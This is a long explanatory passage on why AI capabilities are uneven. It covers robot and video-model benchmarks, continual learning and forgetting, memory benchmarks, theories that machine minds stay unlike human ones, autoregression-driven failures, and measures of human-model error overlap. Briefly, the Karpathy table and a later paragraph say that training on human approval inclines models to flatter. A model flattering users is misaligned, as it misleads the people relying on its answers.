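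So far, robots have a very uneven record. Stanford HAI reports that they succeed at 89.4% of the tasks in RLBench, a set of simulated exercises in moving objects, but at only 12% of household tasks. Driverless cars have done much better. Waymo's were making about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities in 2025, mostly in good weather and with people available to help remotely.

Moravec's explanation doesn't predict this difference, because driving and housework both depend on abilities to see and move that evolved long ago. A more likely reason is that a car only has to steer, accelerate and brake without touching anything, while a household robot must grip objects that vary in shape and softness.

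Robots may eventually benefit from learned world models, which predict how a scene will change, often by generating the next frames of a video. With an accurate model, a robot could test an action in simulation before performing it. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether the video generator Veo 3 had picked up such knowledge without specific training. Across more than 18,000 generated videos, it showed some ability to simulate floating objects and to solve mazes by moving through them frame by frame. It did better than Veo 2 on every task the researchers scored, though specialized programs usually outperformed it.

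However, the realism of generated video is limited. Stanford HAI reports that Veo 3 led with 66.7% on VBench-2.0, which measures qualities such as physical plausibility and consistency in generated video.

Results from image and video generators also suggest that some failures arise because a model has to answer in words. Chen and colleagues let generators solve puzzles by marking the picture, much as one would trace a path through a maze with a pencil. The generators showed promise at following lines, which models answering in words did badly, but they were not reliable.

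It is less clear whether learning to act improves reasoning about anything else, but Toner argues that it might. When her husband worked in a German laboratory, an older scientist with decades of experience there could in principle have advised him over a video call. By the usual definition, that makes the advice a purely cognitive task. Toner doubts that an AI without those years of tinkering could give such advice well.

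Two benchmarks allow a rough check because they include models that Google developed for robots. On ClockBench, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 read 15% of the 180 clocks, seven more clocks than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash (11.1%) but fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro (18.9%). A later version, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, ranked near the bottom on Andon Labs' floor-plan benchmark, just below Gemini 3 Flash, while newer general-purpose models ranked highest.

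The models differ in age and probably in size, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of robot training. A proper test would compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on robot data, using tasks that involve no robot. Still, if robot training fixed spatial mistakes in general, we would expect a model designed for robots to stand out at drawing floor plans. This one did not, and the model that matched people was a general-purpose one.

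### Whether new senses bring new gaps

A defender of the lasting view can reply that each new sense gives a model new ways to fail. Clocks illustrate this too. Advertisers nearly always photograph watches at ten past ten, and image generators have learned to draw that time. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 image models for pictures of three clocks. When the prompt included no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. When asked for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, the 20 current models got all three right only 34% of the time.

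Describing the position of each hand in words didn't help, with 30% of the images fully correct. Adding a drawing of the right dial raised the figure to 75%. So the models could usually draw the hands properly, but often failed to turn a verbal description into positions. The fault also came partly from the training images, so richer input had brought a new bias along with the new ability. More advertising photographs would presumably make it worse, just as more scrambled boards would have barely helped Bhatia's puzzle solver.

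Guo and colleagues found that 23 of the 25 models did worse on video clips than on still images, by an average of 7.3 points, compared with 2.2 points for people. This is partly because many systems see only a sample of the frames. Raising the limit from 10 frames to 500 improved GPT-6 Astra's score on the clips by 17.9 points, which suggests that it had failed many questions only because it saw too few frames.

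The objection is also weaker than it first appears. A model that can't draw can't produce any clock, so learning to draw replaces one complete gap with several partial ones. By that standard, new senses make a model's abilities more even. The partial gaps may still cause more trouble in practice, because people don't ask a text-only model for a picture of a clock, but someone who receives a realistic picture of a watch may not check the time it shows.

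## Whether learning on the job would even out the profile

People overcome many of their weaknesses through practice. A new employee who writes dull reports hears complaints, works out which parts bored people, and writes better ones a few months later. A language model with the same weakness keeps it, because its weights stop changing when the company releases it. It lacks continual learning, the ability to make lasting improvements from experience after deployment without losing earlier skills. A model with this ability could work on its gaps as it came across them, including those its developers didn't know about.

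The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this argument in a June 2025 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast. He had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and he rated them 5 out of 10 at these tasks. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things for themselves and thinking about what the audience liked. With a model, he could only keep rewriting the prompt. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and handing written notes to the next student, who has never played.

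The comparison is a little harsh, because the model has already learned a great deal before each session starts. It is more like an experienced musician who hasn't met the band. Patel also found that models improve within a session. After he rewrote one paragraph of an essay, the model's suggestions for the next could be good, but it lost what it had picked up about his style when the session ended.

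It isn't clear how many gaps this explains. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied below the essay that something other than a lack of learning on the job limits AI at most useful tasks. Coding agents at the time couldn't match what a person does in three hours, which he blamed mostly on their being bad agents or generally confused. He thought fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's own problems, but that no company offered it as an easy feature.

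Demis Hassabis, a cofounder of Google DeepMind, also considers continual learning a missing piece. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said companies train their systems and then release them "kind of frozen", according to The Tribune's *Today's AI cannot make long-term coherent plans* (2026). 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) reports that in April he still named continual learning and memory as obstacles, but that by October he expected AGI in 2028 or 2029.

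Silver and Sutton (2025), two pioneers of reinforcement learning, make the most ambitious case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that models are running out of useful human data and that imitating people can't take a model far beyond them. Their example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human-written proofs and then generated a hundred million more with the help of a program that checks proofs. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn this way from the world, in streams of experience that last for months or years. A health assistant would follow someone's sleep and heart rate, see whether its advice had worked, and adjust. The reward would come from measured consequences instead of a human rater who judges the advice beforehand and may not recognize a better idea.

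### Why new learning damages old skills

The obvious way to build such a system is to keep training the model after release, but training on new material can wipe out old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

A model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, is enough to show how this happens. Given the numbers a and b, it answers w₁a + w₂b. It has learned to answer 2 to (1, 1), with both weights at 1. It then trains only on a new fact, that the answer to (1, 0) is 3. Because b is 0, the second weight has no effect on the error, so training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1. The model now gets the new question right but answers 4 to the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would get both right, and training would reach them if the developer mixed the old example back in.

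Large models have the same problem because most of their weights serve many skills at once. Pretraining mixes its material thoroughly, so every skill keeps getting practice. Experience on the job arrives in sequence, so a month of updates from working on invoices may damage a model's French. Replaying old material protects old skills, but each update then takes more compute, and nobody can replay examples of all of a large model's abilities.

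Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports Sutton's view that forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind their continual backprop algorithm, which keeps resetting a network's least useful units so that they can learn something new. For large language models, this is still only a forecast.

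### Keeping the experience as text

Most current systems avoid the problem by leaving the weights unchanged and saving experience as text. The simplest method is a long context, which keeps the whole record of earlier work in the model's input. Nothing is lost until the record exceeds the input limit, but the model has to process the whole record again each time, which takes a lot of computation.

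*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of these methods. In one of its six tasks, a model answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with deliberately cryptic labels. A column called "vrf" records whether a purchase was verified, and prices are in cents for electronics but dollars for everything else. The model may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of queries it leaves unused. A system that learns how the database works should need fewer queries as it proceeds. Halfway through, the benchmark renames tables and changes the format of some columns, so part of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

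A strong model might earn high rewards without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every problem. If the average rewards are r₁ with experience and r₀ without it, and the maximum is R, the normalized gain is

gain = (r₁ − r₀) / (R − r₀)

A system that scores 0.2 without experience and 0.4 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%. The table gives the average gain over the six tasks for two models.

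| What carries over between problems | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The full transcript | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| A transcript that software condenses as it grows (Claude Code or Codex) | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| Notes that the model rewrites as it works | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Separate memories, with the ten most relevant retrieved at each step (Mem0) | – | 20.2% |
| A playbook updated after each problem (ACE) | – | 8.6% |

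The best system achieved only about a quarter of the available improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the transcript works better than dedicated memory systems. The transcript clearly beat the notes that GPT-5.4 kept and ACE, which was also the most expensive system. Mem0's gain matched the transcript's, although Mem0's total reward was lower. The task sequences also favored transcripts because they contained at most tens of problems, whereas a transcript of a year's work would not fit in a model's context window.

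Written notes last much longer, but they preserve only what the writer thought worth recording. Patel describes Claude Code undoing an improvement that he and the model had worked hard to find, because the summary of their session left out the reason for it. In Asawa and colleagues' tests, Sonnet with notes was the best at carrying knowledge over when conditions changed, but it adapted less well to new information. GPT-5.4 with a full transcript improved while conditions stayed the same but carried over almost nothing when they changed.

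Retrieval systems can store far more than a model can read at once, but they lose whatever the software didn't extract, and the model can't use anything that a given search misses. The search also needs a clue about what to look for. Someone who has learned from a bad experience with a supplier becomes warier of similar suppliers without looking anything up, whereas a model has to retrieve the right memory at the right time.

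A system can also retrieve its past perfectly and learn nothing from it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that many benchmarks supply a history and then ask questions about it, which tests access to information but usually can't show whether a new ability formed. *AhaBench* (2026) comes closer to showing this by keeping a later test fixed and varying the experience before it. Its agents have to explain hidden stories, and their weights don't change. Earlier attempts helped some models, most clearly Qwen 3.6 Plus, which scored 12.57 points higher than it did on the same stories without them. But once hints stopped, every model lost much of the gain it had made with them, mostly because it could no longer explain the story completely.

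### Putting the experience into the weights

Updating the weights during use could preserve things that are hard to put into words, such as a feel for what an audience likes, and the model would not have to reread its history. *A Definition of AGI* suggests doing this with a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights that training adjusts while the original ones stay fixed. Removing the adapter restores the original model, but while the adapter is in use, it can still interfere with old skills.

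Asawa and colleagues didn't test methods of this kind, so the low gains they found don't show how well weight updates would work. Greenblatt thinks reinforcement learning on the job could be quite similar to human learning, since people, in his view, mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust. AI systems are worse at judging their own results and need many more examples, but he considers these differences of degree and says AI is improving at both.

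Another approach gives a network parts that learn at different speeds. The fast parts absorb new information, while the slow parts rarely change, which protects what the model has already learned. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) builds on this idea with a cycle loosely modeled on human sleep. The model takes in new material while awake, then stops to consolidate its recent memories while asleep. One or more smaller models then pass their knowledge to a larger one, which has spare capacity for new learning. In a "dreaming" phase, the system looks for relationships between different kinds of knowledge.

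*Language Models Need Sleep* reports that the method worked on tests of learning new facts, learning from a few examples, understanding long texts, and continual learning. The tests also indicated that growing the model was important. This could limit the method, because a model that must grow as it learns will cost more and more to run. None of these tests resembles six months in an office, the standard Patel set when he offered an even bet that AI would learn on the job as well as people by 2032.

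### Long-term memory in the capability profile

*A Definition of AGI* scores AI models on ten abilities, each worth 10 points, and long-term memory storage was the weakest. The memory questions cover everyday tasks, such as recalling the name of someone met yesterday, summarizing the end of a draft the user shared the day before, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week. GPT-4 scored 0 on this ability, and so did GPT-5 two years later, although it had gained 30 points across the other nine.

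Hendrycks and colleagues say that long contexts and search tools, which they call "capability contortions", hide the deficit without removing it. They argue that a model with an overall score of 90% but no long-term storage would still have a form of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) builds this objection into the scoring by using averages in which high scores in other areas can't make up for a zero.

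Nobody seems to have published later scores on the same scale. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI used to publish charts of how much models learned from repeated playthroughs of a game, but since September 2026 it has kept that analysis internal.

The closest recent evidence is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. Leading models had been scoring about 1%. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and 99.9% with OpenAI software that improved its memory. While playing, Astra wrote its own program libraries to help. This is very fast learning, and it suggests that memory software outside the model can close much of a gap. But according to Forrester, "the learning dies with the run", so Astra would presumably have to work out the same games again the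 next day.

Deployed models in late 2026 work in much the same way. In October, Google Research's *The sleep framework* described them as largely static after release, with knowledge that ends at a fixed date. They can learn a lot within a session, and saved text can carry some of it into the next one, but their weights stay the same until the company trains them further.

Weaknesses usually disappear, then, because the company learned about them and retrained the model. In a passage reproduced in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel described whole businesses building practice environments to teach models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. He argued that if models will soon learn on the job, this effort is pointless, and if they won't, AGI isn't close. This choice is too stark, because people who learn well on the job still benefit from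 training beforehand.

According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, he also predicted that some company would release an early form of continual learning in 2026, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. One of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, replied to his June essay and gave even odds of reaching that level by the end of 2028, arguing that automated AI research would speed up the work.

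### From learning to a flat profile

The scores in *A Definition of AGI* allow a rough estimate of how much continual learning would even out the profile. GPT-5's ten scores were 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3, which have a standard deviation of 3.1. If solving continual learning raised the memory storage score from 0 to 10 and changed nothing else, the standard deviation would fall only to 2.7, the same as GPT-4's. These figures aren't comparable with the index J.

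Patel would expect other scores to rise as well, since a model that could learn would practice whatever it was bad at. That is plausible for some abilities. But GPT-5 scored only 3 out of 10 for speed, partly because it processed images and sound slowly, and learning on the job won't fix slowness that comes from a model's design. Hassabis listed continual learning, long-term planning and consistency as separate problems. He said that a truly general system shouldn't be jagged, but he didn't say that continual learning alone would remove the jaggedness.

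Learning ability is also uneven. In Asawa and colleagues' tests, Claude Code with Sonnet gained 65.1% at predicting sales and 43.6% on the database. The system with the best average, Sonnet with a full transcript, gained very little at poker, working in an unfamiliar codebase, or forecasting disease outbreaks. Experts had confirmed that the outbreak patterns were learnable, but some correlations seem to have misled the models. Stronger models didn't always learn more. With full transcripts, Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%, compared with 6.2% for the more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro. Systems that learn much more on some tasks than on others could well become more uneven with experience.

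All six of those tasks provided feedback, but many jobs provide very little. Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, says that without a feedback mechanism it's hard to expect a model to learn continually. Work that is hard to train for in advance because nobody can check it, such as business strategy, often gives poor feedback on the job too.

Silver and Sutton reply that the world is full of signals, such as profits, exam results and whether someone enjoyed a cake. They propose that a system should learn which signals matter for a user's goal and correct its choice when the user is dissatisfied. This would extend learning well beyond mathematics and code, since a person can say that a cake was dry without being able to write a rule for good cakes. The approach works best where results come quickly and often. A baker gets feedback several times a day, but an executive may get it only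 a few times in a career, and Greenblatt says AI is bad at learning from so few examples.

User feedback also covers only the faults users notice and report, so a system has to find the rest itself. Claude Fable 5.2 didn't notice that its poetry course was dull until Mollick told it, and more practice at writing such courses would not by itself have given it a reason to change. Self-criticism could even make matters worse. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that a system may store its own reflections and later retrieve them as if they were facts. Models can also be slow to give up a wrong idea. On the database task, they often held on to early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

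Another difficulty is that a popular model runs as thousands of copies, and each would learn something different. After a year, a copy working in a law firm and a copy working in a hospital would each be more specialized than the original model, much as people specialize through their work. Patel expects the copies to pool what they learn, so that a single AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. Such pooling is the strongest reason to think continual learning would favor the transient view, because no person can practice every job at once.

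But pooling brings back the problem of forgetting. Suppose one copy of the two-weight model learns that the answer to (1, 0) is 3, which leaves it with weights of 3 and 1, while another learns that the answer to (0, 1) is 5, which leaves it with 1 and 5. Averaging their weights gives 2 and 3, which gets both questions wrong. Training one model on both lessons gives 3 and 5, which gets both right but answers 8 to the original question, where the answer was 2. No pair of weights can get all three right, so the model would need more weights. Large models have far more weights, but they also have far more answers to fit. A law firm also may not want its copy's experience shared.

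Even if experience were pooled perfectly, it would come only from the jobs people give to AI. Morris and colleagues noted that people tend to stop giving it the tasks it gets wrong. Most of the pooled experience would then come from tasks the model already did well, and little from those it did badly. For example, a university that got a dull literature course from the model and went back to human lecturers would give it nothing more to learn from.

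## The argument that machine minds will stay unlike human minds

AI models acquire their abilities very differently from people. Some researchers think this difference matters more than any improvement from extra data, better rewards, cameras or lasting memory, and that people will keep finding the models' mistakes strange.

### From the space of possible minds to "ghosts"

The argument began in philosophy. In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, the British philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman (1984) rejected the idea of a single line between things with minds and things without. He wanted to compare animals, people and programs by their many separate skills and by the designs that produce them. "Clearly there is not just one sort of mind," he wrote, in a passage that Ball (2022) quotes. He later described both a space of designs and a space of requirements that designs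 have to meet, and held that very different designs can succeed in different ways.

Other writers described a larger space of possible minds. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky described all human minds as a tiny dot in this space, and warned against assuming that an AI would be near it. In *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), Shanahan used Sloman's phrase for a space that also includes extraterrestrial minds and creatures that could have evolved but never did. In *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Yampolskiy treated every mind as a piece of software and argued from this that there are infinitely many.

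The argument also needs a reason to think that AI companies' methods lead to minds far from ours, because a huge space of possible minds includes minds like ours too. Karpathy gives one in *The space of minds*. He writes that all animal intelligence is a single point or a little cloud in the space, because one kind of optimization produced it, and that a different kind produces language models. The table gives the main differences, most of them from his list, and the effect one would expect from each.

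| What differs | People and other animals | Language models | Expected effect on the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Survive and reproduce | Imitate human text, then earn rewards and users' approval | Strong near rewarded tasks, inclined to flatter |
| Data | Experience gathered by acting | An archive of what people wrote | Vast knowledge, but weak at what few people write about |
| Body | A physical self to protect | None | Weak at tasks that people solve by looking and handling |
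| Memory | Learning never stops | Weights stay fixed after release | Slow to overcome a weakness through practice |
| Selection | Failure can mean death | Failure can mean lost customers | Gaps that cost little survive |

Karpathy's main argument is that evolution selects for general intelligence in animals because failing at any task can kill them, whereas a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" keeps running. This overstates how general animal intelligence is, because selection for survival gives animals the abilities that their own lives require. Our ancestors' survival never depended on multiplying eight-digit numbers. Evolution also produces specialists. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides thousands of seeds a year, does better on tests of spatial memory than the related scrub jay, which relies much less on stored food.

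The contrast between animals and ghosts comes from an earlier post, *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025), which responds to Sutton's case for learning from experience, as animals do. Karpathy doubts that animals start from scratch, because a newborn zebra runs after its mother within a few dozen minutes, and evolution must have supplied most of that skill. AI companies can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain models on large amounts of text, which he calls "our crappy evolution". The resulting model is, in his terms, a ghost, an imperfect statistical copy of people's documents.

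In a podcast passage that Willison quotes, Karpathy says developers should try to make the ghosts more like animals. But he also thinks it quite possible that the ghosts will end up permanently different from animals, as planes are from birds, and still change the world.

### What the thesis has to mean

The comparison with planes can support two different claims. The weaker claim is that machines will reach the same abilities as humans by other means, just as a plane flies without flapping its wings. The stronger claim is that machines' failures will always look strange to us, however capable the machines become.

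The weak version of the argument doesn't imply lasting jaggedness. A pocket calculator multiplies differently from a schoolchild, yet it reliably gets the products of small numbers right.

The strong version implies lasting jaggedness only if the failures stay fairly common and include things that people find easy. A system that made one bizarre mistake in a billion answers would still be smooth in practice, even if no human would make that mistake. A failure that seems inexplicable to a user may also be predictable to someone who knows how the system learned, and that possibility gives the thesis its most testable form.

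### Predicting failures from the training objective

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used the task language models are trained on, predicting the next word from the words before it (autoregression), to predict how the models would fail. They expected this training to affect performance even on tasks with one right answer, where probability should be irrelevant. They predicted that models would do better at tasks that are common on the web, and better when the right answer is a likely piece of text. They expected likely wording in the question to help too, but less.

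Their main example is a shift cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. By Bayes' rule, the best answer to a coded message is the one that maximizes

P(message | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor measures how well the answer fits the message, and the second is how likely the answer is as ordinary text. Suppose the message decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" A model that applied the cipher perfectly would rule out "own", because one letter doesn't fit. But if the model's decoding is slightly uncertain, "owl" might get a fit of 0.99 and "own" 0.01. If "own" is also a thousand times more likely as the last word, multiplying the two factors gives relative scores of 0.99 for "owl" and 10 for "own", so the model writes "own". McCoy and colleagues claim only that models should behave as if they carried out this calculation, not that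 they actually do.

The experiments covered eleven tasks. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

| Task | Common task or likely answer | Rare task or unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | 76% (letters shifted by 3) | 2% (shifted by 2) |
| Join letters from a list of words | 76% (first letters) | 3% (second letters) |
| Sort words | 80% (alphabetical order) | 32% (reverse order) |
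| Apply a formula to a number | 33% (times 9/5, plus 32) | 0% (times 7/5, plus 31) |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% (answer is an ordinary sentence) | 53% (answer is a jumble) |
| Decode a cipher with a shift of 13 | 51% (ordinary sentence) | 13% (jumble) |

Shifting letters by 2 is no harder than shifting them by 3, but a shift of 3 is common on web pages about codes because Julius Caesar used it. The formula with 9/5 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. GPT-4 also spelled 999 of 1,000 test words correctly, so an inability to tell which letters a word contained doesn't explain its failures on the letter tasks.

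Sorting is a good test of the explanation. In a large archive of web text, "alphabetical order" is about 150 times as common as "reverse alphabetical order", while "ascending order" and "descending order" are about equally common. When sorting numbers, GPT-4 scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so working backward was not in itself the problem.

Another task tested how lacking a body affects the model. GPT-4 had to replace each letter with the one to its right on a keyboard, so that "Good morning" becomes "Hppf zptmomh". A person can do this by looking at a keyboard. GPT-4 got no sentences right, even after a worked example, and typically made 18 errors per sentence. Typing out the keyboard's rows in the prompt reduced that to 8, and listing the replacement for every letter reduced it to 4, with 12% of sentences fully correct. So the model lacked some of the information,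 had trouble reading it from a spatial layout, and had trouble applying it.

McCoy and colleagues took fifteen questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly and asked it to rate the difficulty of each from 1 to 10. It rated every question 1, so its ratings gave no sign of the errors.

The published version of the work, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and found the same effects. The method therefore predicted failures that other companies' models shared and a test designed for people would probably have missed. It didn't show that these failures are unlike human ones, because nobody tested people on the same items.

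### What reasoning models changed

All of these models had learned mainly by predicting text. OpenAI's o1 had also gone through heavy reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, so researchers could use it to test whether a new training objective would remove the effects of the old one.

Optimizing a model for reasoning erased some of these gaps. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, report that o1 scored 100% at joining first letters and 99.9% at joining second letters, compared with 76% and 3% for GPT-4. But o1's accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 again did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also used far more tokens to join second letters than first letters, although it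 got nearly all of both right. For a user who needed only the answers, the gap between these two letter tasks had closed.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found similar trouble in small models trained by reinforcement learning. When a question contained a made-up rule that contradicted known facts, two such models tended to recite the facts instead of applying the rule. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and the smaller one's from 64.2% to 36.0%. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that popular models did worse than very simple statistical ones on randomly generated language puzzles, which no model could have seen before.

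Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, have since run a much larger test of counting, one of the original eleven tasks. They gave 205 models progressively longer strings of identical items and asked how many there were. Every model whose limit they could establish eventually lost count, at a median of 50 items and at most 627. Claude Fable 5 was almost always exactly right up to 317 items and then failed abruptly. Between the oldest and newest groups of models, the median limit rose only 1.6-fold, while the amount of text that models accept grew about 80-fold. The median change from turning on reasoning was zero in 77 models that can run with or without it, even though reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens.

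These results only partly fit the prediction from text statistics. Once a model loses count, many of its answers are round numbers, which are common in text. But GPT-4 was better at counting to 100 than to smaller, rarer numbers such as 59, whereas the newer models are nearly perfect up to a certain length and very poor beyond it. The training objective seems to explain what they guess better than it explains when they start guessing. Dai and Fan suggest another cause. Someone counting identical marks can tick each one off with a pencil, but a model's written notes can't show which items it has counted, because every item looks the same. Passing the string to a program doesn't fully solve the problem, since the two models they tested couldn't copy more than a few hundred items without mistakes.

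### Why AI writing has become harder to read

Research on the prose of language models suggests that some kinds of training other than text prediction make the models less humanlike. Such training should have the opposite effect if text prediction were the main source of their strangeness.

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, compared chats, coding sessions and school essays from 14 models with film subtitles, posts from a programming forum and students' essays. They counted constructions that earlier experiments had shown to slow readers down, such as long stacks of nouns, rare word pairs, and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one (one model wrote that a conversation was "eating its own tail"). All nine of the leading or nearly leading models used more rare word sequences and more of these inanimate subjects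 than people did.

They also translated every sentence into Japanese and back, which roughly keeps the meaning but tends to replace odd wording with common wording. Most of the difficult constructions became rarer, so the models could have said the same thing more simply. But translation has the same effect on human prose, so the direct comparison with people is better evidence.

Small models that had learned only from text changed little in translation and were closest to the students on several measures. In Olmo, a family of openly released models, the effects were larger in the version trained to follow instructions than in the text-only version, and larger still in the version trained to reason.

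Clark and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code rewards short, dense expression, with no reader to object. To test whether this could happen, they trained a small model to turn data about events into English sentences and penalized long answers. Without a second penalty for drifting from its original style, the model dropped the optional "that" over 98% of the time, however small the length penalty. People drop it or keep it depending on what follows. The habit spread to phrases outside the training that also have an optional "that", but to only one of four unrelated constructions.

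The experiment shows a possible cause, not what any company did. The study also measured features of texts rather than whether readers understood them. Still, it complicates the story about origins, because here imitation kept the models close to people and later rewards seem to have moved them away. The shift is apparently reversible, since Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer difficult constructions than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons.

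### Mitchell's case from unhumanlike failures

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a broader case in her June 2026 Yale Review essay. She starts with mistakes that seem unlike human ones. In one arithmetic problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Apple researchers found in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse when they added irrelevant details like this.

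Mitchell infers that any internal picture of the world these systems have is unlike ours. She attributes this to their lack of a body, a sense of self, curiosity and any stake in how things turn out. She says most AI researchers have treated these as irrelevant to intelligence. There is some evidence that the models' curiosity, if they have any, differs from people's. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose what to work toward, and their choices didn't match those of human participants.

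The essay is weakest where it attributes strange failures to missing bodies and drives. Another of Mitchell's examples is a 2018 program that learned to recognize cancerous skin lesions partly from the rulers beside them, because doctors had often measured the malignant ones. The program learned from images rather than language. Its fault came from a misleading pattern in a fixed set of examples, and better-chosen examples might have corrected that fault without giving the program a body or drives.

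Mitchell also quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence. Ilya Sutskever argued the opposite a year later, saying that predicting text well requires learning about the world and the people the text describes. The disagreement matters less now because the leading models also learn from images and from practice on problems.

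### Whether a different origin leads to a different end

One objection is that language models aren't very alien, because they learned from us. Karpathy largely accepts this and calls his ghosts "muddled by humanity". Some of the models' oddest errors may only be exaggerated versions of human ones. People often read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" as if the daughter received the candle, and McCoy and colleagues expect many people decoding the message about the owl to write "own" too. They think people rely less on probability and could set it aside more easily, but that is a difference of degree.

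Training toward human preferences is a less convincing reason to expect humanlike minds. It rewards what people like to receive, which can be quite different from what they would produce. Karpathy expects it to lead to flattery, and earlier research that Clark and colleagues cite found that it favors long answers.

Models and people also face the same world, which matters most when a task has one right answer. Two minds that both become accurate at a task like addition must give the same answers, whatever their origins. Separately trained models may come to represent the world in similar ways, though that wouldn't by itself make them resemble people. Even if models and people agree on the correct answers, researchers still have to measure whether the models' remaining errors are like human ones.

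Biology shows that similar systems can keep traces of their different origins. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately, and the two kinds work in much the same way. But the human eye has no light receptors where the optic nerve leaves the retina, which creates a blind spot that the octopus eye doesn't have. This flaw is a permanent result of how human eyes evolved, though most people never notice it because each eye sees what the other misses.

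The cipher example suggests that a trace of this kind stops mattering once a model learns the task precisely enough. Suppose more training lowers the fit of "own" from one in a hundred to one in a million. The products are then about 1 for "owl" and 0.001 for "own", so the model answers correctly. It still favors likely text as strongly as before, but this no longer changes the answer. Something like this probably happened with o1 and the second letters of words. A different origin therefore need not lead to a different end state, at least for tasks that a model can learn this precisely.

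The strong version of the thesis then depends on tasks where training never gets that precise, either because nobody can check the answers or because nobody has a reason to try. Anthropic had an obvious reason to make Opus 5.5's writing easier to read, since its customers read it, but very few of them need the model to count 400 identical symbols.

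## Whether models make more human-like mistakes as they improve

A model can be as accurate as people at a task and still fail on completely different items. To find out whether this is changing, several research groups have given people and models the same pictures or questions and compared which ones each got wrong. The overlap between their mistakes and ours should grow if models become more like us as they improve, and stay small if their different origins keep them unlike us.

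### Measuring shared mistakes

Simply counting how often two observers agree doesn't work, because accurate observers agree most of the time even if their errors have nothing in common. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this. It considers only whether each answer was right or wrong. If two observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong will be about

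c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If the share on which they actually agree is c_obs, their error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

κ is 0 when errors coincide only as often as chance predicts and 1 when both observers fail on exactly the same items. A negative κ means that they share fewer errors than chance predicts.

Suppose a person and a model each recognize 80 of 100 pictures. By chance, both would be right on 64 and both wrong on 4, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 76%, κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. Both are wrong on eight pictures instead of the four expected by chance.

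Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, showed how to interpret κ when two observers are equally accurate. For example, a κ of 0.25 is what we would see if the model copied the person's result, right or wrong, on a quarter of the pictures and answered the rest independently.

### Why very accurate models get low scores

κ is hard to interpret when one observer is much more accurate than the other. Suppose the person still recognizes 80% of the pictures but the model recognizes 99%. Even if the person also misses the one picture the model gets wrong, they agree on only 81%, compared with 79.4% by chance, and κ is about 0.08. The table shows how the highest possible κ falls as the model improves.

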